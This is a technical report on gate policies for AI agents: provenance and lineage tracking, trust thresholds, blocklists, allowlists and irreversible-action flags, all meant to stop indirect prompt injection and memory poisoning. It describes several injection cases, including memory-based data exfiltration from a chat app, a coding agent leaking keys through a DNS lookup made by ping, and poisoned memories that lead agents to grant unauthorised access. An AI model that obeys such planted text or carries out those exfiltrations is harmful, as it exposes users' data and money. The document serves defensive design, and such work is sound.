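# Gate policies for AI agents: trust thresholds, lineage blocklists and allowlists, and irreversible-action flags

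## What a gate decides and what it needs to know

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, fetch a web page, write a file or send money. A gate is a check outside the model that allows, denies or holds each action the model proposes before it runs. Simple gates check only the action. Others also check where the information behind it came from, because an agent takes in a lot of text from strangers and a language model cannot reliably separate that text from its owner's instructions.

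### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the history so far (the user's request, tool outputs, notes from earlier sessions) and proposes an action, and separate software, the executor, runs it. The result is added to the history, and the loop repeats. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the history at step t as hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), with observations alternating with actions, and treats the next action as a draw from the model's policy π given hₜ. That draw depends on every observation in hₜ, regardless of who wrote it.

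Indirect prompt injection exploits this. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes it from direct injection, in which the attacker puts the malicious instruction into the user's prompt. In an indirect injection, the instruction sits in a webpage, document, email, database entry or tool output that the agent reads, so the attacker needs no login.

The text can also take effect later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which an untrusted document or website added instructions to the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image.

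The rest of this report uses a more ordinary example. An accounts assistant reads an email from a supplier's mailbox that mentions a new bank account. A fraudster with access to the mailbox wrote the email. The assistant stores a summary as a note. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to settle that supplier's open invoice. The assistant retrieves the note and proposes the "email payment", which would go to the account named in the note. On the same day, it proposes the "record payment", a monthly fee to a different supplier, using the amount and account from a supplier record that the user checked and confirmed. A good gate stops the email payment and lets the record payment through.

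*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces almost the same route through the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on its owner's machine. OpenClaw stores an email as a note that includes a web address from the email. Days later, an innocent request from the owner makes that address part of a scheduled job, which the software treats as the owner's own. The paper establishes that this path exists in the code, but leaves measuring how often such an attack succeeds to later work.

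### Why the text of the action is not enough

For both the email payment and the record payment, the executor receives the name of the payment tool, an amount, a payee and an account number. Nobody can tell from these four fields alone whether the account number belongs to a fraudster. Yan and colleagues give the example of an invoice. The user asks for payment to one account, but a line in the invoice redirects the money to another, and a guard that judges the call as a whole passes it as a normal payment.

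Permissions also fail to separate harmless uses from harmful ones. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Lists of harmless commands have the same problem when an attacker chooses the arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, a coding agent, asked for human approval before many shell commands but let the network test `ping` run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the DNS lookup that `ping` performs.

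Checking the action alone is still useful. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that reads a typed description of a command (its verb, its operands, the zones it touches) and returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. When the executor consulted this gate, escapes in the benchmark fell from 25 to zero and no benign payload was lost. A command that touches a forbidden zone is wrong no matter who asked for it, but the same payment call can be right or wrong depending on who supplied the account number.

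Checking who wrote the note doesn't settle that, because the assistant wrote it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) treats this as the hard case for any defence of agent memory. The attacker plants only the source material, and the agent produces the harmful entry through its ordinary summarising. A cryptographic signature on that entry verifies because the agent really is its author, so the gate has to check the sources the entry came from.

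### Provenance and lineage

Provenance is the record of who or what supplied a piece of information, when, and through which channel. For the email, that means a sender, a date and a mailbox. Lineage is the chain or graph of earlier items from which an item or action derives.

Lineage is a directed graph. Each item is a node, and an edge runs from each derived item to every item that went into it. The graph has no cycles because an item can derive only from things that already existed. Any item a gate reaches by following the edges back is an ancestor, and an original source, where the edges end, is a root. The email payment leads back to the note, and the note to the email, which is a root. The record payment leads back to the supplier record and then to the user's confirmation.

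Real lineages branch, and the email payment also descends from the user's request to settle the invoice. A gate that only checked whether the user appears somewhere in the lineage would therefore approve the fraud. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues treat the parts of an action separately. The user or the deployment must authorize the operation and its target, while external material can also support the other arguments. An emailed invoice may supply the amount but not the recipient.

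A summary must not lose the origins of what it summarises. Maloyan and Namiot write τ(b) for the source tags an item b receives on arrival and Π(b) for the tags it has accumulated. For an item that some process f derives from b₁ to bₙ, the rule is

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ)).

A derived item carries every tag of everything that went into it, so rewording the email cannot remove the sender from the note's tags, or from the tags of the payment call that the model later composes from the note.

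How much to trust each tagged source is a separate judgement. Ouyang and Hou divide sources into three classes. Trusted sources are the user's prompts and entries the host program writes on the user's explicit authority. Semi-trusted sources are sandboxed or audited tools, whose output may still pass on an attacker's content. External sources include fetched web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents outside the owner's control. A supplier's email also belongs in this class. All of this assumes that the system captured the lineage correctly, which is itself a hard problem.

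### Where the gate sits and what it returns

The natural place for the gate is between proposal and execution. Yan and colleagues call this moment the commitment point, because an external effect cannot be withdrawn once it has happened. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which deals with software delivery, is more flexible and allows a gate at any point where an undesirable consequence can still be avoided, such as the step that deploys a finished program.

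The gate has to be outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and uses a reference monitor, which the agent cannot bypass, to permit or reject every action under a policy. OpenClaw shows why warning the model is not enough. According to Maloyan and Namiot, it wraps outside content in special markers and adds a security notice, but both go only into the model's context. No later code checks them, so if the model ignores the notice, the provenance information it carried has no further effect.

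Formally, a gate is a function, so it can only distinguish cases whose inputs differ. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines one as g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}. A gate with those inputs would catch the email payment if the database held a confirmed account for that supplier. If the note is the only source for the account number, the gate has nothing to compare it with. *LivePI* (2026) gives its gate the whole context along with the proposed action, and adds a third outcome to ALLOW and BLOCK called REVIEW, which pauses execution until a person approves.

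A fourth outcome worth having is a request for fresh evidence. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this Reverify, in a system that keeps a provenance graph over memory shared by several agents. Unlike a hold, which asks a person to decide on the existing evidence, Reverify brings in new evidence. For the email payment, someone would call the supplier on a number already on file.

Holding an action helps only if the person reviewing it can see what is wrong with it. In the OpenClaw scenario, the owner sees the name of the tool call but has no way to connect the web address inside it with an email from days before. If an approval screen shows only "Pay supplier, €4,200", the user will probably approve it. Adding "account number from an email received three weeks ago, never confirmed" gives the user something to check.

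A gate can make two kinds of error. A false allowance lets a harmful action through, such as paying the fraudster, and a false denial stops a legitimate one, such as paying the monthly fee. The false allowance is worse here because the fraudster's money may be lost for good, while the fee is only late. But nobody would use a gate that prevented false allowances by refusing everything. A hold on a legitimate payment starts as a delay and becomes a false denial if nobody answers.

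Published scores can obscure the difference between the two errors. Wang and colleagues report that MAP-Graph succeeded on 94.96% of 2,700 synthetic tasks, but only 72.70% of its decisions exactly matched the prescribed one. On clean tasks, where only a correct Allow counted as success, its success rate was 90.22%. An overall success rate that counts any safe intervention as a success hides some of the legitimate work that did not go ahead.

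### Four families of gate

- A trust threshold allows an action only if a trust score, a number that grades how far an item, source or agent may be relied on, reaches a set limit.
- A lineage blocklist denies an action if a listed source appears anywhere in its lineage.
- A lineage allowlist permits an action only if its lineage contains, or consists of, listed sources.
- An irreversible-action flag marks a tool or call whose effect the system cannot undo, and the gate holds whatever carries the mark.

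In this example, the gate has the whole lineage, the blocklist includes inbound email, and the allowlist requires the account number to come from a source the user confirmed. The policy families treat the two payments as follows.

| Family | Email payment | Record payment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust threshold | Deny or hold: the email's low score carries over to the note | Allow, if a confirmed record scores high enough for a payment |
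| Lineage blocklist | Deny: an inbound email is an ancestor | Allow: no listed source is an ancestor |
| Lineage allowlist | Deny: no confirmed source for the account | Allow: the lineage reaches the user's confirmation |
| Irreversible-action flag | Hold for approval | Hold for approval |

The flag cannot separate the payments because it depends only on their effect, which is the same for both. The other three policies can, but small changes make them produce the wrong result. If the amount of the monthly fee had come from an emailed invoice, the blocklist would have denied that payment too. If the gate checks only one step back, it finds a note by the assistant in one case and a supplier record in the other, and misses both the email and the confirmation. The blocklist then allows the fraudulent payment, and the allowlist stops the legitimate one.

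### Default denial and integrity levels

The choice between listing what to forbid and listing what to permit is much older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier, is to refuse access by default and have the system identify the conditions for allowing it. They argued that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

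The argument also applies to agents, with one weakness: an agent may re-plan after a refusal, so the user might not learn that a payment was wrongly denied until the unpaid supplier sends a reminder. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted every access checked, and were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since authority can change in the meantime. The same concern applies to a supplier record that the user confirmed last year.

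Current gates differ in what they do when they can't establish that a call is allowed. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), every call is denied at first, only the resource owner's policy can make it eligible, and any applicable prohibition stops it. The gate in *Agentic process evidence* blocks a call when evidence is missing. *Reason Less, Verify More* lets a call go ahead if the gate's own code crashes, so that bugs in the gate do not create new false denials. That may be tolerable for a call that the operator can reverse, but with bank transfers, a crash would let a fraudulent transfer through.

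The second idea comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Military security had concentrated on who may read secrets, but Biba asked who may alter information that others depend on. He assigned an integrity level to every active program and stored object. He also distinguished direct threats, which he compared to a knife attack, from indirect ones, which he compared to poisoned food. He observed that to guard against indirect threats, a system must identify at each access the information's ultimate source and the path it travelled, which amounts to a requirement for lineage.

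Biba offered three mandatory policies, and the accounts assistant would fare badly under each. The strict policy forbids a program to read anything below its own level, so the assistant could never open the supplier's email. The ring policy lets it read anything and restricts only what it may modify, which leaves the assistant itself to notice that the account number is suspect. Under the low-water mark policy, a program s that reads an object o drops to the lower of the two levels:

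il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

When the assistant reads the email, its level drops to the email's, and it can then make neither payment. Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can cut itself off from its own work and recover only by starting over.

A lineage graph eases the difficulty by attaching a trust level to each item instead of to the whole program. The email payment has the email's trust level, and the record payment keeps that of the user's confirmation, even though one assistant proposed both. This helps only if the system can tell which items led to which payment, which is difficult when the note and the record are side by side in the model's context.

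## Recording lineage that the gate can rely on

A gate that checks lineage depends on records that other software made earlier, sometimes weeks earlier. The system labels each input as it enters, records the parents of anything the model writes, and keeps those records where the model cannot change them. When the model proposes an action, the system works out which stored items support it. A mistake at any of these four steps gives the gate a wrong lineage, which the gate cannot detect.

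### Labelling inputs at entry

The software that receives an input should assign its source label, because it can identify the channel the input came through. In the accounts assistant, the mailbox connector marks the supplier's email as external before the model reads it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory firewall called PPMF that follows this principle. PPMF takes the source label from the channel and adds a confirmation label only in response to an event in the user interface, so an email containing the words "user-confirmed" is still marked as external.

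PPMF ranks sources on six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. An item with no label counts as unknown. A trusted tool can still pass on an attacker's text, such as a payment reference that a fraudster typed, so when a tool reads external data, PPMF gives its output the trust level of the tool's least trusted input. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the platform assigns wrong labels.

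### The memory record

Ouyang and Hou specify the record that MemLineage keeps for every item in memory. The record for the note about the supplier's new bank account would look like this.

| Field | What it holds | In the supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier | A unique ID | The note's own ID |
| Content | The text, encrypted if the operator wishes | The summary with the new account number |
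| Writer | A user, agent, tool or external source | The assistant |
| Source hash | A SHA-256 fingerprint of the original data | Fingerprint of the email |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the prompt at the time of writing | Fingerprint of everything the model had in front of it |
| Trust level | 0 trusted, 1 derived from trusted items, 2 derived from untrusted items, 3 external | 2 or higher |
| Parents | IDs of the entries it derives from | The email's ID |
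| Weights | An influence estimate from 0 to 1 for each parent | Close to 1 for the email |
| Timestamp and nonce | The time of writing, and a random value that makes the record unique | Three weeks before the payment |
| Signature | The writer's digital signature over all the other fields | Made with the assistant's key |

Higher trust numbers mean less trust. MemLineage computes a derived entry's trust level from its parents' levels, ignoring any parent whose weight is at or below a cutoff. The hashes let an auditor confirm that a saved copy of the email is the one the agent read. Nobody can reconstruct the email from its hash, so the system also has to keep the original.

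### What a signature proves

If someone with access to the memory store changes the note's trust level from 2 to 0, or removes the email from its parents, the signature no longer matches and MemLineage drops the entry at retrieval. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the assistant's key wrote exactly this record, including its trust level and list of parents.

A signature does not prove that the list of parents was complete, that the summary matches the email, or that the account belongs to the supplier. Ouyang and Hou show what can happen when parents are missing, using a scripted two-session test. In the first session, the agent saved a summary of an external vendor document to memory. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and proposed to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and had no recorded parents, so the email went out. The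 gate stopped the email when parents were also recorded, because the summary was still linked to the vendor document.

Signatures also don't reveal missing records. To address this, MemLineage keeps an append-only log built as a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes in which any change to an entry changes the hash at the top. To delete an entry, the host adds a marker with the entry's ID and the reason, and the original log line stays. A full write takes about 214 microseconds and a check about 82, compared with 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a typical model call.

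The model must not handle the keys or the labels. In MemLineage, the host program can hold the agent's private key. When the software retrieves an entry, it wraps the text in markers that carry the entry's ID and trust level. The gate reads those markers and ignores the model's account of which entries it used. An attacker who controls the host program could forge everything, and MemLineage does not try to defend against that.

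### Who should record the parents

A system can ask the model to name the parents of whatever it writes, or it can have the runtime, the software that operates the agent loop, log them. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, compared the two in teams of agents that hand information to each other. Their runtime logged six values that it could observe directly:

- the identity of the message or note
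- the identity of the protected record it concerned
- its immediate parent
- the policy version in force
- whether the agent had seen the raw source
- the item's position in the series of transformations

In the development scenarios, models recorded complete lineage in 69.17% of the graphs, where a graph is one full run of a team. The runtime recorded complete lineage in every graph, in both the development and held-out scenarios.

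Models record lineage more completely when the instructions explain the fields carefully. On a separate set of 840 graphs, models that received only the data type of each provenance field produced complete lineage in 202. When the instructions also explained what a correct value would be, the number rose to 834. A builder would still have to test such instructions again for each new model and workflow.

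Better instructions did much less to help agents report authority correctly. In 676 of those 840 graphs, at least one agent still misreported what permission an outside source had claimed, or failed to treat that source as untrusted. A lineage can correctly trace an account number to an email and still describe the email as authorised. The runtime should supply trust levels for the same reason it should supply parents.

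Runtime logging can record which items were in the model's context, but not which ones the model used. By default, MemLineage treats the results of the most recent retrieval as the candidate parents of the next entry. This catches a parent that the agent fails to declare. But if the assistant reads the email, looks up the supplier record and then writes its note, the email could be missing from the lineage because the supplier record was the latest retrieval. Logging everything in the context when the agent writes an entry would be safer.

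Ouyang and Hou tested an agent that wrote a memory entry with no declared parent and no retrieval before it. The entry passed as trusted and the harmful action ran. Their stricter setting denies any sensitive action based on an entry without parents. It also blocked a legitimate action based on an instruction the user had stored directly, so an operator who turns it on must ask users to confirm such instructions again.

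### Estimating how much a parent mattered

If the model had twenty items in its context when it wrote a note, a plain log records all twenty as the note's parents, though most are irrelevant. MemLineage offers three ways to set the parents' weights.

The coarse method gives a weight of 1 to every item that appeared in the retrieval results or tool output. It never underweights a logged parent, but it marks many notes as untrusted because of text that had no effect on them.

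The second method uses another language model as a judge to score how much each candidate influenced the new entry, which adds a small model call to every write. Because a candidate may contain instructions aimed at the judge, MemLineage passes the text as quoted data, tells the judge not to follow any instructions in it, and limits the input to 20 candidates of 2,000 characters each. The judge therefore misses an account number that appears after the first 2,000 characters of a long email.

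The third method uses attention, the numbers inside a model that govern how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. It adds up the attention between the new entry and each candidate across all the model's layers. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally do not provide.

There is little evidence on how well the last two work. Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with preset scores in their tests and left the attention method for later work. They found that with a cutoff of 0.3, an external parent with a weight of 0.5 kept the entry untrusted and the gate stopped the action, but at a weight of 0.2 the parent no longer counted and the action ran. If no parent is above the cutoff, MemLineage marks the entry as trusted unless the operator changes that default.

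*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with a similar name, provides figures from real text. It compares each output sentence with passages from the inputs using embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. It picked the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which of three models had written them. The test was small, with 63 to 70 sentences per model from ten Chinese question-answering cases. For two of the models, the system recognised only 60% of the sentences that came from the web, so a gate that relied on these results would miss a lot of external material. LMLineage also runs after the agent's turn, so its results may arrive too late for the gate to use.

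For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, the coarse method is the best choice for now. Its mistakes are false denials, which a person can correct, while the other two methods can lose a parent that matters to the gate's decision without any warning.

### What consolidation removes

Many agents have a consolidation step, in which a language model rewrites conversations into short standalone facts. Lineage most often disappears at this step. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured the effect of this step with an agent that grants or denies access requests. The memory system received a casual remark that a user called Alice had been promoted to admin, although her real clearance was viewer. The agent then used whatever the memory returned to handle Alice's requests.

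Kwon compared two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with a control that stored each message verbatim. Both products turned the remark into a statement of fact every time, a laundering rate of 1.00, and the control never did. With the mem0 version in memory and no defence, all five models granted 72% of the requests, which was every request above Alice's real clearance. Adding an "unverified" tag reduced the average share granted to 38% for mem0 and 37% for LangMem.

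To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompt in different wordings. The agent granted 0.81 of requests when the claim was stated flatly, and the same share when it cited a forged "system of record". Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference on only one model. Expressing doubt had a larger effect, with "probably an admin" lowering the rate to between 0 and 0.40. But four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat assertion.

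This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but lost the role in a session that the memory never received. The agent then granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated the fact and the agent granted none. A supplier's account details could become outdated in the same way after the supplier changes banks.

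The rates are exact counts for hand-built scenarios, not estimates of how often this happens in practice. Most of the models are also small or old by current standards. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, had a grant rate of only 0.05 on hearsay. A stronger model may well take more notice of doubt, but only if the doubt is still in the memory.

One remedy is to tell the consolidating model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty. In Kwon's test, this cut the rate of wrong grants from 0.45 to 0.10 and left confident, authoritative statements unaffected. But it doesn't stop an attacker who writes a confident lie. Storing everything verbatim isn't enough either. Without a tag, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the casual wording, and the other four models still had a grant rate of 0.72. This is a strong reason to keep the source in a separate field that the gate reads, so that the decision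 doesn't depend on the wording or the model's reaction to it.

Xu and colleagues found the same loss of source when six other models did the summarising. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection, 95.8% to 100% of the consolidated memories presented external content as the user's own history or workflow.

OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026) describes the problem in a working product. OpenClaw consolidates its memory in a background process called dreaming, which merges entries from different sessions. The session ID is available whenever the software writes to memory, but according to the plan, OpenClaw recorded it only in file paths, line prefixes and headings. After one dream cycle, there was no reliable way to trace a memory back to the sessions it came from.

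The plan, which OpenClaw accepted on 25 August 2026, adds a table that links each memory entry to its source sessions and to an origin class (owner, agent, untrusted or system). When the model merges entries, ordinary code applies the union rule from the previous section, so the model never handles the origins.

OpenClaw designed this mainly to exclude certain sources from memory and to delete everything that came from a given person or session. A gate would need more than that, because an agent can also edit its memory files directly during a session, and for those edits the plan records only which session edited which file. If the accounts assistant wrote its note that way, nobody could tell which line came from the email. A cautious gate would give the whole file the trust level of the least trusted session that had edited it.

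### Binding an action to the items that support it

Even with good records of stored items, the gate still has to find out where the values in the payment call came from. PPMF does this with fixed rules and no language model:

1. If the call carries explicit memory IDs, PPMF uses those.
2. Otherwise, it converts the arguments to a standard form and looks for the same account, address, file or recipient in the metadata of stored memories.
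3. If several memories match, or match only in part, it keeps all of them and applies the trust level of the least trusted.

Xu and colleagues state the principle for each claim q that links a memory to an argument:

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here supp(q) is the set of sources that support the claim, and auth is their level of authority. Only an endorsement that the platform has recorded can raise the result, and it must cover the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

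In the email payment, the account number matches the note, which descends from an external email, so the payment has external support. A confirmed memory of the supplier's postal address doesn't help, because it contains no information about the account. In the record payment, the number matches the supplier record that the user confirmed.

As a side effect, the third rule could let anyone who knows the supplier's real account number, which is printed on every invoice, block a legitimate payment. If a stranger emails the number to the assistant, a search by value finds both the confirmed record and the email, and the gate uses the email's trust level. An explicit pointer to the supplier record prevents this, because pointers take priority over matches. But a misled model could point to the supplier record and pass the fraudster's account number, so the gate should also check that the record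 contains the value in the call.

Models also make copying mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an agent correctly reported that an action was authorised but then inserted a stray full stop into the object's reference, so the runtime rejected the call. Matching is also unreliable when a value changes form, for example when a model reorders or encodes its fields. When Zhang and colleagues replaced literal matching with decoders for such changes, fewer prohibited actions got through in 22 of 40 comparisons. More got through in eight because the decoders missed plain values that literal matching would have caught, so a gate should use both methods.

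### How fine the labels should be

The coarsest option is to give the model's whole context one label, set by the least trusted thing in it. This is simple and needs no binding, but like Biba's low-water mark policy, it would block both payments. Ouyang and Hou compared it with labels on individual arguments in 13 scripted actions that had a legitimate purpose but mixed trusted and untrusted text. The whole-context label blocked all 13 actions. Argument-level checks blocked the attacker's value in every case and still allowed nine of the actions to complete, in some cases with a value substituted from a trusted record.

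Labels on memory entries are in between. They are easy to store, but an entry that combines a confirmed amount with an emailed account number gets one label for both. Sentence-level labels, as in LMLineage, would separate the two, but with the error rates described above.

Labeling entries and binding arguments is a practical combination, and it works best when each entry holds one fact. If the assistant saves the supplier's new delivery date and new bank account as separate notes, a later confirmation of the date cannot be mistaken for a confirmation of the account.

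### How many steps to keep

The retained depth, h, is the number of derivation steps that the system stores. The email payment needs two steps, one from the call to the note and one from the note to the email. If a monthly consolidation merges the note into a supplier summary, the payment needs three. Each rewrite adds a step, so an agent that frequently consolidates needs more depth than its tasks alone would require.

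The design that uses the least storage records only each note's direct parents and traces lineage back one step at a time. It can trace to any depth, provided that nobody deletes the records in between. At standard field sizes, MemLineage's IDs, hashes, timestamp, nonce and signature take 168 bytes, and each parent adds about 24 bytes for its ID and weight. A note with eight parents therefore needs about 360 bytes on top of its text, and a million such notes need about 360 megabytes.

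Some systems may prefer to copy the ancestors into every record, so that the gate needs only one lookup and old records can go. If each item has b parents and no two share an ancestor, the number of ancestors to copy is

b + b² + … + bʰ = b(bʰ − 1)/(b − 1).

With eight parents per item and 16 bytes per ID, this comes to 128 bytes for one step, about 9 kilobytes for three and about 600 kilobytes for five. Real lineages share many ancestors, so the true figures would be lower, but the size still grows quickly with h.

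A third design keeps only the original sources, as OpenClaw's plan does with sessions. The list grows with the number of distinct sources, not the number of steps, and it remains intact if the intermediate data is deleted. But it doesn't record the path from the sources to the result. A reviewer could see that an email and a user's confirmation both contributed to an account number, but not whether the user confirmed the number before or after the email changed it.

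For most agents, it makes sense to keep the original sources on every record, and to keep links to direct parents for as long as storage allows. When a retention rule removes an old note, the system should delete the text but keep the ID, parents and trust level. If it must cut the lineage, it should mark the cut. Without that mark, the oldest surviving item looks like an original source, and a summary of a stranger's email can pass for the assistant's own knowledge. Stored depth is useful only up to the gate's window, which is the number of steps the gate reads.

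## Setting a trust-score threshold

Unlike a blocklist or an allowlist, a trust threshold allows for degrees of trust, so a source can score high enough for an agent to use it in answering a question but too low for the agent to make a payment based on it. Before choosing the threshold, a builder has to decide what the score describes and how to combine the scores of several ancestors.

### What the score describes

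A source score grades a channel or a sender. It is easy to assign when an input arrives, but it can be out of date. The supplier's mailbox may deserve a high score until a fraudster gets into it.

An item score grades one stored piece of information. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a defence for memory that several agents share, calculates each item's risk from 0 to 1 as a weighted sum of eight signals. Provenance has the largest weight, 0.24, and lineage has 0.20. The other signals include instructions in the item's text and claims there about the item's own reliability. The limit depends on the operation. A risk of 0.48 blocks retrieval, but 0.34 is enough to stop an item moving from one agent's private memory to the shared store.

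A weighted sum can hide a serious problem. An item with the worst possible provenance and nothing else wrong scores only 0.24, which is below both limits. MAPLE-Guard therefore has separate rules that ignore the total, such as one that keeps anything marked external out of the shared store. Xiong and colleagues don't claim their weights and limits are the best.

MAPLE-Guard also raises an item's trust by 0.03 after each successful task that used it and lowers it by 0.05 after each failed one. In the main tests, the benchmark's reference answers determined which tasks had succeeded. When Xiong and colleagues removed this feedback in one benchmark, the share of tasks the agents got right under attack fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. An accounts assistant has no reference answers, and may learn that a payment went to the wrong account only when the supplier complains.

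An agent score rates the program that writes or acts. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores every agent that uses a shared memory, stamps the agent's current score on each entry it writes, and stops agents below 0.3 from writing or deleting. In one simulation, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to write contradictory entries, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. But each entry keeps the score the agent had when it wrote it, so the first contradictory entries would still carry a high score.

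An agent score can't separate the email payment from the record payment, because the same assistant proposes both. To separate them, the system has to carry a source score along the lineage.

### Minimum, maximum and product

Suppose the supplier's email scores 0.4, the step that summarised it scores 0.9, and the user's request to settle the invoice scores 1.0. The minimum of the three is 0.4, the product is 0.36, and the maximum is 1.0.

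Taking the minimum gives an item the same trust score as its least trusted ancestor. PPMF, the memory firewall described in the previous section, uses this rule. Repeated rewriting doesn't lower the score further, as long as each step is at least as trustworthy as the source.

Each imperfect step lowers the product. If each score were the probability that a step left the information intact, and the steps were independent, the product would be the probability that every step left it intact. In practice the steps are rarely independent, because the same model usually does all the rewriting. A simple product can also count the same bad email twice if two branches of the lineage lead back to it.

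Taking the maximum trust score along a lineage is dangerous, because the fraudster's account number would get the high score of the user's request. The maximum is the right choice between alternative sources, though. If a confirmed supplier record and an unsolicited email contain the same account number, the record is sufficient by itself, and the email shouldn't lower the number's score.

A payment needs more than one of these rules. The gate can use the minimum or the product to score each supporting item along its own lineage, then take the best item for each argument, and finally the worst argument:

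trust(action) = min over q of { max of ρ(m) for m ∈ supp(q) }

Here q is an argument such as the account number, supp(q) is the set of items that contain its value, and ρ(m) is the score of item m along its lineage. With this rule, a stranger can no longer block a payment by emailing the supplier's real account number. If the confirmed record had taken the number from the email, its lineage would give it a low score.

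### MAP-Graph's path trust

MAP-Graph calculates ρ for a memory m and an agent a that wants to use it as

ρ(m, a) = S × I × F × P × V × A,

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues give these values for the factors.

| Factor | What it reflects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S, source trust | The least trusted original source | That source's score, or 0.80 if the lineage contains no source |
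| I, path integrity | Warning labels anywhere in the ancestry | 1, multiplied by 0.25 for untrusted or poisoned, 0.45 for private or sensitive, and 0.15 for revoked |
| F, transformation | Losses from rewriting | 1 minus 0.08 for a message between agents, 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each derivation step, but at least 0.35 |
| P, permission | Whether the agent may read the item | 1 or 0 |
| V, verification | Ancestors with high trust | 1 plus 0.05 for each, up to 1.20 |
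| A, writer reliability | The agent that wrote the item | 0.95 by default |

The formula takes the lowest trust value among the sources and multiplies it by the other factors. Each warning label counts once, so ten untrusted ancestors lower the score no more than one does. The threshold is 0.30 when the agent only gives an answer, 0.60 for most other actions, and 0.85 for high-risk ones.

The note about the new bank account is a summary one step away from an email with an untrusted label. Assuming again that the email has a source score of 0.4, the note's path trust is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 1 × 1 × 0.95, or about 0.08, which fails all three limits. The supplier record has a fully trusted source, one derivation step and one high-trust ancestor, so its path trust is 1 × 1 × 0.97 × 1 × 1.05 × 0.95, or about 0.97, which passes all three.

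The default of 0.80 is the weak point. If the software loses the link between the note and the email, the untrusted label disappears too, and the note's path trust rises from 0.08 to 0.66. The note could then support any action that isn't high-risk. A missing source should lower a score, as it does in PPMF.

The verification bonus also needs care because four high-trust ancestors raise the score by a fifth, even if none of them is related to the account number.

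### Testing the best memory or the worst

MAP-Graph compares the limit with the highest path trust among the memories that support an action. If the assistant retrieves the note (0.08) and a confirmed record of the supplier's postal address (0.97) for the email payment, the maximum is 0.97. The payment then passes the test for high-risk actions because of the address record, despite the note's low score.

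MAP-Graph would still block this payment, because an earlier rule stops high-risk actions whose supporting memories have an untrusted ancestor. But that rule depends on the email's label, so it doesn't apply if the link to the email is missing. In that case, the gate would let the payment through if it used the maximum trust score, but stop it if it used the minimum, which would be 0.66.

Using the minimum trust score over everything retrieved causes false denials. MAP-Graph retrieves up to five memories for each query, and one irrelevant, low-trust newsletter among them could block a legitimate payment. An attacker could deliberately block payments by sending emails that the assistant's search is likely to find.

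Both tests go wrong because they score memories that don't supply any part of the payment. If the gate scores each argument separately, neither the postal address nor the newsletter affects the account number's score. Wang and colleagues regard the action-time threshold as the main remaining weakness of their system, since all 41 actions the system wrongly allowed came from the tasks on action risk. They don't report how many of these a minimum would have caught.

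### A threshold is also a depth limit

When scores multiply, a minimum trust score also limits the number of derivation steps. For example, if the original source has a perfect score of 1 and every step has a score of 0.9, the trust score after n steps is 0.9^n.

| Steps | Product | Passes 0.85? | Passes 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.810 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.729 | No | Yes |
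| 4 | 0.656 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.590 | No | No |

If each step in a lineage scores s, the lineage passes a threshold θ for at most ln θ / ln s steps, rounded down. At 0.9 per step, a lineage fails even the 0.30 threshold at the twelfth step.

If the assistant consolidates its memory every month, a confirmed supplier record's trust score would fall below the threshold for high-risk payments after the second month and for ordinary actions after the fifth, even though nothing about the supplier had changed. The user would see a payment fail that had always worked before, and the log would contain only a low score.

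MAP-Graph's scores fall more slowly because it subtracts 0.03 for each step instead of multiplying. With a perfect source and one high-trust ancestor, a memory fails a threshold of 0.85 at the fifth step and a threshold of 0.60 at the fourteenth. It never fails a threshold of 0.30, because the transformation factor stops falling at 0.35. Summaries and messages between agents lower the score faster.

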